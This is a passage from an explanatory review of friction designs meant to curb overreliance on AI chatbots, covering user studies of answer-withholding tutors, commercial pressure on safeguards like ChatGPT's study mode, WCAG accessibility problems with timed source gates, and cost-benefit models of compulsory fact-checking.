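Writing without AI was more mentally demanding, on average, than using four of the six designs, but it was the least frustrating alternative to the ordinary chatbot. People therefore seem to have minded the designs' obstacles more than the thinking. However, *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, based on a NASA workload measure, in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort.

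Timer Lockout and Elenchus had almost the same overall workload, but Elenchus was more mentally demanding, while Timer Lockout took about twice as much extra physical effort. One participant said Elenchus's questions were "giving directions on what you can think about". With Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal, the same person was preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info". Another couldn't scroll through the text properly with Hold Reveal because it occupied both hands.

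Effort spent on the task can be wasted too. One participant had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting information, but Elenchus kept asking questions. Another complained about having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words" with Think Multiplier.

User Echo was the least frustrating design but helped recall the least. Chen and Gero suggest that an initial contribution from the user may not be enough, because the chatbot could then supply fairly complete text for the user to adopt. The low frustration may therefore have been a sign that User Echo changed less about how people worked.

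Many participants adapted how they worked to the obstacle they faced. They sent an average of six prompts with Less is More, compared with two with the ordinary chatbot. One asked for a thesis statement, then the first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples, and so had to plan the argument. Another, using Hold Reveal, asked the chatbot to shorten its reply to "a couple sentences". A participant using Timer Lockout said "I just wrote it myself" after giving up on the chatbot's text.

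Other users tried to get the ordinary chatbot back. Two padded their prompts with repeated letters or the chatbot's own text to meet Think Multiplier's length rule. Because longer prompts allowed longer replies, the padding may also have given them more AI text. Such workarounds defeat the purpose of friction, since the user still spends time on the obstacle but does no extra thinking.

### What people do when they can leave

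Participants in Chen and Gero's experiment received a $30 gift card and worked through every design, so their ratings show how annoying each design was but not whether anyone would have stopped using it. In the Communications of the ACM article, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva gives his expert opinion, without measurements, that users of consumer products "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", even when those demands improve their decisions. Most of the field evidence comes from education, where some AI tutors withhold answers so that students have to think.

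The best logs are from Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, which gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils who had fallen behind in maths used Khan Academy during remedial lessons. In the second year, the researchers matched 563 pupils' messages to Khanmigo with their exercises. Although 96% of these pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

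Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions made up 39.4% of the messages pupils sent, and clicks on suggested prompts made up 24.2%. Another 12.6% were low-effort replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Pupils in the trial improved at maths, but by about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

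Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it, a much lower figure than the trial's. The two figures are not directly comparable because the trial counted anyone who had ever sent a message, and its pupils used the software in compulsory lessons.

Low use does not prove that pupils left because Khanmigo withheld answers. The trial had no group with a tutor that gave answers, and for most of the trial pupils had to open the chat themselves. Many pupils may ignore optional help of any kind. *Access is Not Enough* (2026), which reports two trials of an AI literacy platform, found that nearly half of the pupils assigned to use it without a human tutor never used it, despite having time set aside for it.

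Making the tutor more visible may not be enough either. In January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open automatically. Between the autumn and spring terms, pupils who were still in the remedial lessons increased their weekly practice from 42 to 48 minutes but did not chat with it more often. The change had no comparison group, so something else could have hidden an effect.

A stricter design worked better in a companion experiment that Chalkbeat describes. The AI appeared without being asked, and pupils had to answer correctly before they could move on. Pupils with the AI worked more slowly but more accurately. A week later, they also did better on similar problems without AI, though Oreopoulos and Low call this effect small and imprecise.

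Students outside a supervised classroom can open another chatbot. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), an instructor describes a question-asking tutor for about 15 university students. The instructor found it excellent for those willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away".

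*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) provides numbers on this kind of switching among 132 programming students. Their assistant either helped directly or asked Socratic questions, and either could or could not see the problem they were working on. Among students whose Socratic assistant could see the problem, 23% (7 of 30) said they had also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, but the difference was not significant. The Socratic group whose assistant could not see the problem was within the lower range, even though its members had to send about 11 messages per problem, at least twice as many as any other group. These results do not establish whether Socratic questions lead students to use other chatbots.

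Some designers let users switch off the restrictions. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Porter, 2025) describes an assistant for a programming course with a "See Solution" button that did this. Designers can see when students press such a button but not when they open another website. Students mainly used the button because they wanted help solving problems, were short of time, lacked self-control or were curious. Someone who opts out because of a deadline may still want the restrictions on another day, so a high opt-out rate does not prove that people dislike a design.

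A safeguard also achieves less when people abandon it. Suppose that people accept 70% of wrong answers from an ordinary chatbot, 60% with a mild safeguard and 50% with a strict one, and that those who leave go back to an ordinary chatbot. If 5% of people abandon the mild version, its overall acceptance rate is 60.5%. If 40% abandon the strict version, its overall rate is 58%, which is still slightly better. The strict version does worse than the mild one only if more than about half its users leave. An experiment in which nobody can leave would measure the 50% rate but not the effect of people going back to an ordinary chatbot.

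### Whether people like what helps them

People may not notice what they gain from extra effort, so low satisfaction does not necessarily mean that a design is bad. In a 2019 experiment at Harvard by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, physics students learned more in classes where they worked on problems themselves, but felt they had learned more from polished lectures.

AI can produce a similar gap. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. In Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024), Bastani says that students with unrestricted access did not seem to realise they were using the AI as a crutch.

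Surveys disagree about whether students want AI to withhold answers. In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), 68% of students preferred direct help to indirect guidance such as hints, while 62% of educators preferred indirect guidance. But in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3% of the 330 students surveyed wanted an AI tutor to give them the correct answer when they were stuck. Direct help can include a clear explanation, which may account for much of the difference.

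Students' behaviour may also differ from what they say in surveys. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) examined logs from a university's AI assistant from before it restricted homework help and found that students tried to get direct answers. These were not the students surveyed, but the same person could sincerely want a tutor that makes them think and still ask for the answer the night before a deadline.

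Annoyance is not a reliable sign that a design benefits people. In Chen and Gero's experiment, writing without AI led to the best recall and the least added frustration. People can also like tools that help them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that, of 1,414 informative answers on what students liked about the AI, a third mentioned better recall, understanding or problem solving, 23.2% mentioned content tailored to the course or greater trust, and 14.5% mentioned saving time. Students were asked only what they liked, so the answers do not show how many were dissatisfied.

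Quality ratings can be a poor guide to why people use a tool. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), 61% of the cybersecurity students who compared an AI tutor with human teaching assistants rated the AI tutor worse at clearing up confusion. The advantage they mentioned most often was that it was always available. A safeguard that makes a chatbot slower may take away what keeps people using it.

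### Commercial pressure on unpopular safeguards

A company that depends on frequent use has a reason to remove anything that makes people leave, even if it improves their decisions. The effect of delays on ChatGPT gives some idea of this pressure. In 2025, OpenAI began automatically sending some questions to slower models that reason before answering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, this raised the share of free users using these models from under 1% to 7%. In December, OpenAI ended the automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan.

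A source familiar with the decision said that switching users to reasoning models had reduced the number of daily users, because these models can take minutes to answer. They also cost more to run, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a way to save money. The delay was a side effect of better answers, but a delay added as a safeguard would probably face the same pressure to be removed, even without higher running costs as a second reason.

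ChatGPT's study mode is closer to a safeguard, since it asks questions and gives hints before it gives answers. In *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI promised to help users work through problems "instead of just getting an answer". But Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) notes that users could turn it off at any point in a conversation, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI gave parents and schools no way to require it.

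A critic's 2026 blog post, *Another death in the AI-in-education family*, reports that study mode had disappeared from ChatGPT's ordinary menu. OpenAI told the blogger that users could still open it by typing a slash. An OpenAI researcher said that ChatGPT would instead detect when students were studying and avoid giving them answers. The blogger blames a shift towards business customers, but OpenAI does not seem to have published figures on how many people used study mode or how often they turned it off.

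The option has since returned. By late October 2026, OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* described a menu item that users could switch off by deleting an icon. Parents could now set hours during which new chats on a teenager's linked account start in study mode. Some universities and schools could require it in ordinary chats, although students could still open a different chatbot.

Safeguards that users dislike may last longer when someone other than the user chooses the product. Khan Academy responded to low use by building Khanmigo more closely into its exercises, and its founder, Sal Khan, wrote that "we had to make productive struggle harder to sidestep" (quoted by Chalkbeat). It could do this partly because school districts assign the software. A company that sells a chatbot directly to users would risk losing them to a competitor that gives answers immediately.

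## The cost to accessibility

Accessibility is whether people with disabilities can perceive, operate and understand an interface, whereas usability is how quickly and easily people in general can get things done with it. The main accessibility standard is the World Wide Web Consortium's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2023). WCAG covers physical, sensory, cognitive, language and learning disabilities, among others. It consists of testable rules called success criteria. Level A criteria are the minimum, and Level AA criteria go further.

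Chen and Gero's Hold Reveal design requires users to hold down four keys to see a reply. This is a nuisance for most people, but someone who can use only one hand might never see a reply. Average completion times exclude anyone who cannot finish the task. A keyboard fault stopped one of the 24 participants from using the design, so Chen and Gero based its results on the other 23. All their participants were between 18 and 44, so the ratings of physical demand do not cover older people either.

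### Hover cards, hidden lists and sidebars

Many blind people and some people with motor impairments do not use a mouse, so a hover card has to open when they move to the citation with the keyboard, as well as when someone points at it. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.13 Content on Hover or Focus (Level AA)* sets three more conditions. Users must be able to close the card without moving the pointer or their place on the page, for instance with the Escape key. They must be able to move the pointer onto the card without it vanishing. The card must also stay open until they leave or close it.

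These conditions matter most to people who magnify the screen. The magnified view follows the pointer, so a card can cover the text they were reading, and they may have to move the pointer to see the rest of the card. Harvard University's *Content on hover or focus* adds that people with tremors can find it hard to keep the pointer on a small target.

A collapsed source list is easier to make accessible. A keyboard user can open it with a button, and a screen reader can announce whether it is open. Screen-reader users usually go through a page in order, so they may even prefer a list they can skip.

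W3C's *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2021) supports both showing and hiding sources. It says that people with impaired memory or attention need to reach important information without scrolling or taking other actions. But it also recommends small chunks of content and short summaries, which are the usual reasons for collapsing the rest.

He and Liu's sidebar put each source level with the sentence that cited it. A sighted reader can match the two by position, but a screen-reader user needs a link or a label, so the benefits that He and Liu found may not extend to blind users. The experiment also tracked attention through mouse movements, which would miss anyone who used only a keyboard. Coloured markers need a second cue as well, because WCAG does not allow designers to convey information by colour alone.

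### Waits, time limits and key holds

A delay before an answer appears may not disadvantage slow readers, because they can use the time to read. A limit on how long the answer stays visible is much worse for them. Chen and Gero's Timer Lockout showed each reply for 15 seconds at a time. Someone who reads 240 words a minute could finish a 120-word reply in two viewings. Someone who reads 80 words a minute would need six, and would have to find their place again each time. Even in Chen and Gero's fairly young sample, one participant who ran out of time called having to reveal the text again "a waste of time".

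W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* lists many people who may need longer, including people with low vision and deaf people for whom written text is a second language. A website that sets a time limit must usually let users do one of three things:

- turn the limit off in advance
- adjust it in advance to at least ten times the default
- extend it at least ten times, after a warning that gives them at least 20 seconds to respond

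A 15-second limit would therefore have to go up to at least 150 seconds if the designer chose the second option.

The exception for essential time limits probably does not apply, even if a designer argues that the limit is the point of the safeguard. A limit is essential only if there is no other acceptable way to provide the same information and functions, and a chatbot can show its reply without a timer. A better argument for the designer is that users can reveal the text as often as they like, since W3C generally exempts content that repeats under the user's control.

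Delaying an answer so that users can read its sources can also impose a time limit, if the answer then replaces the sources. Keeping the sources on the screen removes that limit for slow readers, but blind users still need to know when the wait begins and ends. Under W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)*, screen readers must be able to announce a message such as "Searching..." without moving the user elsewhere on the page. When a "busy" message vanishes, a sighted person can see that the answer is ready, but a screen-reader user may hear nothing. A short announcement that the answer is ready can fix this, though a countdown spoken every second would interrupt anyone trying to read the sources.

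The four-key hold probably breaks a more basic rule. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.1 Keyboard (Level A)* says that people must be able to use every function from a keyboard "without requiring specific timings for individual keystrokes". Its examples of such timings are pressing several keys within a short period and holding one down for a long time before it registers. Chen and Gero's design does not exactly match either example, because the text appears as soon as all four keys are down. But people who type by speech, with an on-screen keyboard or with a breath-controlled device may have no way to hold four keys at once. An ordinary "Show reply" button would avoid the problem.

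Designers can easily overlook the rule's timing clause. *The 2.1.1 "specific timings" Clause* (Roselli, 2026) reports that only one of ten simplified versions of the rule mentioned it. Roselli, an accessibility specialist, checked them shortly after finding a violation on the website of the furniture retailer Wayfair.

### Reading tests

Better code can fix most problems with hover cards and timers, but it can't fix a test that is too hard to read. Someone with dyslexia may understand a source but misread the question about it. Someone with an intellectual disability may need both the source and the question in simpler language. A person reading in a second language may know the subject but fail because of one unfamiliar word. Tests of written responses can also penalize misspellings. Prober.ai, the prototype that withholds suggestions until a student defends their essay, checks for words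 such as "because". A student who writes "becuase" could fail because of the spelling rather than the argument, unless the software allows for misspellings.

One WCAG rule restricts the use of cognitive function tests at login. These are tasks that require people to remember, manipulate or transcribe information, and W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* includes puzzles, calculations and correct spelling among its examples. If someone cannot solve a puzzle, a website generally has to offer them help or another way to log in. The rule would not stop the website from requiring the same person to pass a comprehension quiz before seeing an AI's answer.

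W3C's advice on cognitive disabilities applies to such a quiz. *Do Not Rely on Users Calculations or Memorizing Information* recommends that each step contain all the information a person needs to continue, which is not the case when a quiz hides the source before asking about it. It also advises against requiring fast responses, and suggests helping people fix mistakes rather than making them start again. *Ensure Processes Do Not Rely on Memory* calls for an easier option for people who need one. W3C states that websites can meet WCAG without following this guidance, so a quiz can meet the standard and still shut people out. W3C nevertheless describes the issues the guidance addresses as "essential for people with certain disabilities to be able to use digital technology".

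More than half of the parents given Ma and colleagues' quiz never passed it. People with reading difficulties would probably fail more often, but how much more is hard to estimate because it would depend on the text and the questions.

### Sources that people cannot read

A source gate whose controls work perfectly can still exclude people if the source behind it is inaccessible. For example, a scanned PDF may contain only images of the pages, with no text for a screen reader to read. An ordinary chatbot would at least give a blind user its answer, but a gate would leave them with neither the source nor the answer. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on accessible 3D modelling, cites disabled researchers who used AI for accessibility tasks and found that the source material, the AI's output or the means of checking it was often inaccessible.

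AI tools can read many scanned documents aloud, but the user then depends on a second AI to check the first. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that commercial software recognises printed English with 99% accuracy but printed Arabic with less than 75%. If the software misreads a figure in the source, a true claim may look false.

If users must open a source before they can continue, the chatbot's designer has to provide another way through for people who can't read it, because the designer cannot repair another publisher's inaccessible PDF. Under WCAG, one inaccessible page can make the entire series of steps fail. The simplest solution is to show the relevant passage as ordinary text in the chatbot.

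### How blind people check AI output

Most research on how disabled people check AI output concerns blind people, and much of it is about image descriptions. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 Americans, 25 of them totally blind and one with low vision, about apps that describe what a phone's camera sees. Participants tested the apps in familiar, low-risk situations, used touch and other senses, compared several apps, and asked sighted people for help when they thought it was worthwhile. Some thought confidence ratings would save time by letting them discard weak results, while others expected the extra information to interrupt what they were doing.

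Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision Americans who used screen readers. Participants found it easiest to check the AI's answers when they already knew the subject. One noticed a measurement error from their own knowledge, not from any sign of uncertainty in the AI's answer. People are therefore least able to check when they most need the AI's help, although this is true of sighted users too. For financial, medical and navigation tasks, participants preferred to ask a person.

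One participant's screen reader read out an AI's answer, but the participant could not find the text on the page to copy it, which would make it harder to paste a claim into a search engine or another chatbot. Participants also told Dey and colleagues that accessibility had improved a great deal. Both interview studies recruited mainly through the National Federation of the Blind and chose people who already used AI, so participants may have been better at checking AI answers than most blind people.

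The best experiment tested a safeguard that gives people more information instead of making them stop. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people to find unreliable claims in AI descriptions of nine difficult images. For three images, participants got one description. For another three, they got a list of nine descriptions, three from each of three AI models. For the other three, software combined nine descriptions into one text that kept their differences (such as "red, pink, or magenta") and added a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed.

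| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reported as unreliable, per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or unverifiable claims correctly reported, total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly reported as false or unverifiable, total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1–7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

(The first row also includes opinions and a few irrelevant comments.)

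With the combined version, participants found five times as many false or unverifiable claims as with a single description, while their mistaken reports rose less than threefold. This suggests that they became better at spotting errors, not just more suspicious. But the comparison favours the versions based on nine descriptions, because these contained more claims to report. Calculating d′ would also require the number of true claims that participants did not report.

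With the combined version, 94% of the reports were based on inconsistencies between the descriptions, so participants would probably miss an error that all the models made. This is the approach's one major weakness, but 14 of the 15 participants still preferred seeing the variations to a single description.

### Older and autistic users

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) compared 74 older and 56 younger adults. The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in AI, but only 12% of the older group had ever used a large language model, compared with 84% of the younger group. Many older people could therefore have to learn to use a gate and the chatbot at the same time. The older group scored lower on every cognitive test except vocabulary, so an untimed reading task might suit older people better than a test of speed or memory. But the experiment was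 about moral dilemmas, not checking facts. The older Chinese adults in Yu and colleagues' experiment only judged screenshots of a chatbot, so that study does not show how well older people can use one with added steps.

A verification prompt that users must answer before getting a response could keep some autistic people from the help they came for. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) found that autistic users used ChatGPT for tasks such as planning and getting started. One said it "lets you outsource your executive functions", and another turned to it when overwhelmed at a public pool. Someone in that position should not have to answer a question about a source before getting help. Most such requests do not depend on a disputed fact, so limiting the prompts to factual claims would avoid many of these cases.

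None of these studies tested a timed reveal, a key hold or a comprehension quiz on the people it would be most likely to exclude. The conclusions about those designs are inferences from WCAG and other W3C guidance. Such inferences can identify a likely barrier, but not how many people it would stop or how much those who got past it would benefit.

### An accessible source gate

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with a timed source gate which investment firm committed $5 billion to India. The user has to keep each of three source pages open for 20 seconds and scroll to the end. The pages then disappear, and the user has 30 seconds to answer a multiple-choice question about them from memory. A wrong answer sends the user back to the first page.

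| Timed gate | Barrier | Accessible gate |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the original pages | Some are inaccessible | Shows passages as text, with links to the originals |
| Requires scrolling and a minimum time | Some screen-reader users read without scrolling | Has no scrolling or waiting requirement |
| Hides the pages before the question | The user has to remember them | Keeps the passages visible |
| Allows 30 seconds for the question | Some people need longer to read or respond | Has no time limit |
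| Restarts after a wrong answer | The user loses their place | Offers help and another try |
| Reveals the answer silently | A screen-reader user may miss it | Announces "Answer ready" |
| Has no other way through | Some people can never pass | Gives everyone a "Skip to the answer" button |

The question in the accessible gate is "Which passage reports a $5 billion fund for India?" Users can pick one of the three passages or "None of these" by keyboard, touch or speech, without typing anything. When the chatbot's answer appears, the passages stay beside it for comparison.

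*Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a chat interface that could serve as a model for the announcements. The researchers tested and refined it with a blind co-author. Screen readers announced when the AI was thinking and read out each new reply. Hidden labels and headings identified who had written each message, so users could jump between messages without listening to the whole conversation.

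The redesign keeps the main protection of a source gate. Users still see the evidence before "BlackRock" can anchor their judgement, and those who don't skip have to decide whether any passage fits. Removing the minimum time probably does little harm, because Ma and colleagues found no clear evidence that enforced time improved understanding.

Other changes weaken the gate. With four options and a second try, someone who guesses at random will pass half the time, and a wrong guess no longer sends them back to the start. Short passages can also leave out important context, as the three paragraphs in Irons and colleagues' experiment may have done.

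The skip button is the largest concession to accessibility. If 30% of users skip the gate and would have benefited as much as the rest, the gate loses 30% of its effect. But people who could not pass the timed gate can now get an answer. Designers would still have to test the new version with disabled people, as W3C recommends, because meeting WCAG would not prove that they could use it comfortably.

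### Exempting disabled users

A company could instead keep the timed gate and let disabled people turn it off. One objection is that this would leave them with less protection against false claims than everyone else. Chen and colleagues cite research in which blind people found only about half of object-recognition software's errors, and in which blind and low-vision people were more likely than sighted evaluators to find AI image descriptions plausible.

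Those findings do not show that blind people need a source gate more than others. A sighted person can compare a description with the image, but no one can tell by looking whether a firm launched a fund. Blind and sighted people can both check that claim if the sources are accessible. The interviews also show that many blind people are already cautious about AI.

Exemptions also have a practical problem, because people would have to disclose a disability or find the right setting. According to W3C's guidance, people with cognitive and learning disabilities are less likely to have a formal diagnosis than people with physical or sensory ones, so an exemption that required proof would miss many of them. A skip button for everyone avoids this, but it also lets people skip the gate when it could have helped them.

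A safeguard that some users cannot get past protects them poorly. If the AI is right 90% of the time, these users lose nine true answers for every false one they avoid, and they may turn to a chatbot with no safeguards.

Optional sources, which reduced overreliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment, can still give some protection to people who skip the gate. A chatbot could also offer a summary of where several models' answers differ, like the one Chen and colleagues tested. To find out whether these options protect people as well as the gate does, researchers would have to compare how many true and false claims people accept with each.

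## Whether interfaces should require checking, make it easier or leave it optional

Even a source gate that everyone can pass takes time from every user, so a designer needs a reason to require it rather than make it optional. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, come close to providing one. They argue that chatbots built for effortless use lead people to hand over their judgement, and that deliberate friction is a "foundational technical prerequisite" for governing AI. They propose that several AI systems present conflicting answers so that users have to decide between them. The proposal is theoretical, and they concede that minimising effort works well for low-stakes searches, so even they would not add friction to every answer.

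### The argument for compulsory checking

The full argument has five premises:

1. People accept false AI claims that they could have caught.
2. A required step makes them examine the evidence.
3. Examining the evidence improves discernment.
4. The gain exceeds the cost.
5. No gentler design does as well.

Users may be unable to catch many errors even when they are required to check. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever explanation the AI gives. A compulsory check would only waste time in those cases. But people also miss errors that they could have caught. When the AI in the meal experiment was wrong, people did far better without it than with its plain explanations. Users can therefore catch some errors, although a task with photos of food cannot show how many of a chatbot's errors an ordinary user could catch.

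People may also complete a required step without thinking, as when they padded their prompts with repeated letters. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman raises a related doubt in a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Her first reaction to research on forcing functions is often disappointment that "all you have to do is interrupt people". She suspects that the harder problems arise when people already reason deliberately but start from mistaken beliefs or intuitions. An interruption would do little for a user who is convinced that BlackRock launched a fund for India. Hullman still thinks that getting people to stop and think may have a large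 effect compared with other designs, and that researchers should say so when the interruption, rather than a clever new explanation, produced the benefit.

Defenders of a source gate can reply that it gives people evidence as well as a pause. Hullman's point still applies to how researchers should test it. If a gate does no better than an equally long interruption, working with the sources has added nothing.

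People who examine the evidence may still become more cautious without getting better at judging when to rely on the AI. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists the meal experiment among studies of interventions that reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a test of three interventions for LLMs that had much the same result. Some groups in that test also became more confident after relying on the AI when they should not have.

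Part of the disagreement is about measurement, because overall accuracy can stay the same even when people become more discerning, as seems to have happened in the meal experiment. Sources also seem to do something that a pause does not, since optional sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* similarly concludes that an AI's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they include outside information suited to the subject. These findings are a good reason to build a required step around sources, but they do not show that people required to open sources would benefit as much as those who choose to.

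### When a required step is worth its cost

Whether the gain exceeds the cost depends on how often the AI is wrong and what is at stake. A simple rule combines these:

net benefit per claim = q × Δa × L − (1 − q) × Δr × M − c

Here q is the share of claims that are false, Δa is the fall in the share of false claims that people accept, and Δr is the rise in the share of true claims that they reject. L is the loss from accepting a false claim, M is the loss from rejecting a true one, and c is the loss from carrying out the step itself.

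The values in this example are invented. The step lowers acceptance of false claims by 15 percentage points (Δa = 0.15) and raises rejection of true ones by two points (Δr = 0.02). Accepting a false claim costs $50, and rejecting a true one costs $10. The step takes one minute, which costs $0.25 for someone who values an hour at $15. The first two rows of the table use these values. The last two suppose errors have become harder to spot, so the step lowers acceptance of false claims by only five points.

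| | Gain on false claims | Loss on true claims | Cost of the step | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% false, Δa = 0.15 | $0.75 | $0.18 | $0.25 | $0.32 |
| 2% false, Δa = 0.15 | $0.15 | $0.20 | $0.25 | −$0.30 |
| 10% false, Δa = 0.05 | $0.25 | $0.18 | $0.25 | −$0.18 |
| 2% false, Δa = 0.05 | $0.05 | $0.20 | $0.25 | −$0.40 |

The checking step breaks even when about 5.8% of claims are false if the errors are fairly easy to spot, and at about 17% if they are harder. At an error rate of 2%, the step would lose money even if it took no time, because rejecting true claims would cost more than avoiding false ones would save.

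Better models therefore weaken the case for a compulsory step because they make fewer errors and the errors that remain are harder to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, so the drop in errors may itself make the remaining ones harder to catch. Verifying very accurate output could then take more effort rather than less.

Higher stakes can reverse this. At an error rate of 2%, accepting a false claim would have to cost about $149, rather than $50, for the step to break even, or about $446 if the errors are hard to spot. Many medical, legal and financial decisions involve larger losses than that. But rejecting a true claim can also cause large losses in those fields, for instance when a patient turns down a treatment that works.

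A larger number of claims does not by itself justify compulsory checking. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by 50%. A chatbot could likewise cause more harm in total as people ask it more questions, even if each answer is more reliable. But the total burden of compulsory checking would also grow, so it would still be worthwhile only if its benefit outweighed its burden for the average claim.

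The rule leaves out some longer-term effects. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) considers an organisation that relies on an automated check and then temporarily loses it. People who have kept up their ability to find errors are then valuable, even if their checking seemed a waste of time before. But an organisation could probably get this benefit by having staff check a sample of claims. The rule also uses averages, which hide the users who cannot complete the step and so lose every true claim behind it.

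### Making checks easier

The last premise, that no gentler design works as well, is the hardest to defend. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable weakness. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking a suggestion or doing the task themselves against the ease of accepting it. A forcing function changes this comparison by requiring effort, but a designer could instead make checking easier.

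Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. The AI's suggestion was right 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so these participants could catch the error by following the route instead of solving the maze.

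The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no clear difference in the small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in the medium ones, where they had expected a benefit. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), written directions did not help at any difficulty level, because following them was as much work as solving the maze. Overreliance fell further when the highlighting made errors more obvious, for example by changing colour after the route crossed a wall. It also fell when people could earn a larger bonus for correct answers.

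These results show that people may check more when checking is easier, even if nobody requires it. But the mazes were an ideal case, because whenever the AI was wrong, its explanation contained visible proof of the mistake that people could spot without outside knowledge. A chatbot's explanation of a false claim usually contains no such proof. Vasconcelos acknowledged in the Stanford article that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task yourself, and said, "Maybe we need to build some."

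An easier check must still help people catch errors. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, neither short extracts nor AI explanations made people more accurate than the full article did, and people with explanations missed more errors.

Making an AI's work easy to check can make the AI less capable. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) compared two ways of solving 120 grid puzzles. A model that gave only its answers solved 93 of them at the largest budget, but requiring a program that people could inspect reduced this to 68. However, seven puzzles were solved only by the versions that wrote programs. A user who would never have inspected the program would mostly lose from the requirement.

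Easier checks are attractive mainly because they save time for people who would check anyway, whereas a compulsory step takes time from everyone. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author who makes a scientific paper easier to verify does the work once, while every later reader benefits. The same is true of a chatbot that links directly to the relevant passage instead of to a long report.

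Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, provides a mathematical argument for easier checks. In this model, a worker searches an AI draft for an error and decides how long to look. Checking pays only if the share of drafts with an error is above

average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a missed error wastes 600 minutes and a repair takes ten, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. While the risk of an error is above this threshold, a worker who judges that risk correctly checks less as the AI improves, so errors get through at the same 0.85% rate. A better AI therefore saves time but does not reduce missed errors until it is good enough for the worker to stop checking. A better interface that halved the time needed to find an error would lower the rate to about 0.42%. The exact results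 depend on Lijo's assumptions about how searching works, and the model leaves out true claims that people reject by mistake.

Making checks easier is not enough if people see no reason to check, because accepting an answer takes almost no effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises that "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance," which is impossible if taken literally. Checking can be the better choice only if people expect errors to have consequences for them, and the same work acknowledges that a shallow review becomes rational when those consequences feel remote.

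People can also be wrong about the risk. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra mistakes. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested the first case with an AI reviewer. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer was a single model with explicit instructions about costs, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave. Still, people who think a chatbot is almost never wrong have little reason to check its claims, even when an excellent link makes checking easy.

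### Adding friction only where it is likely to help

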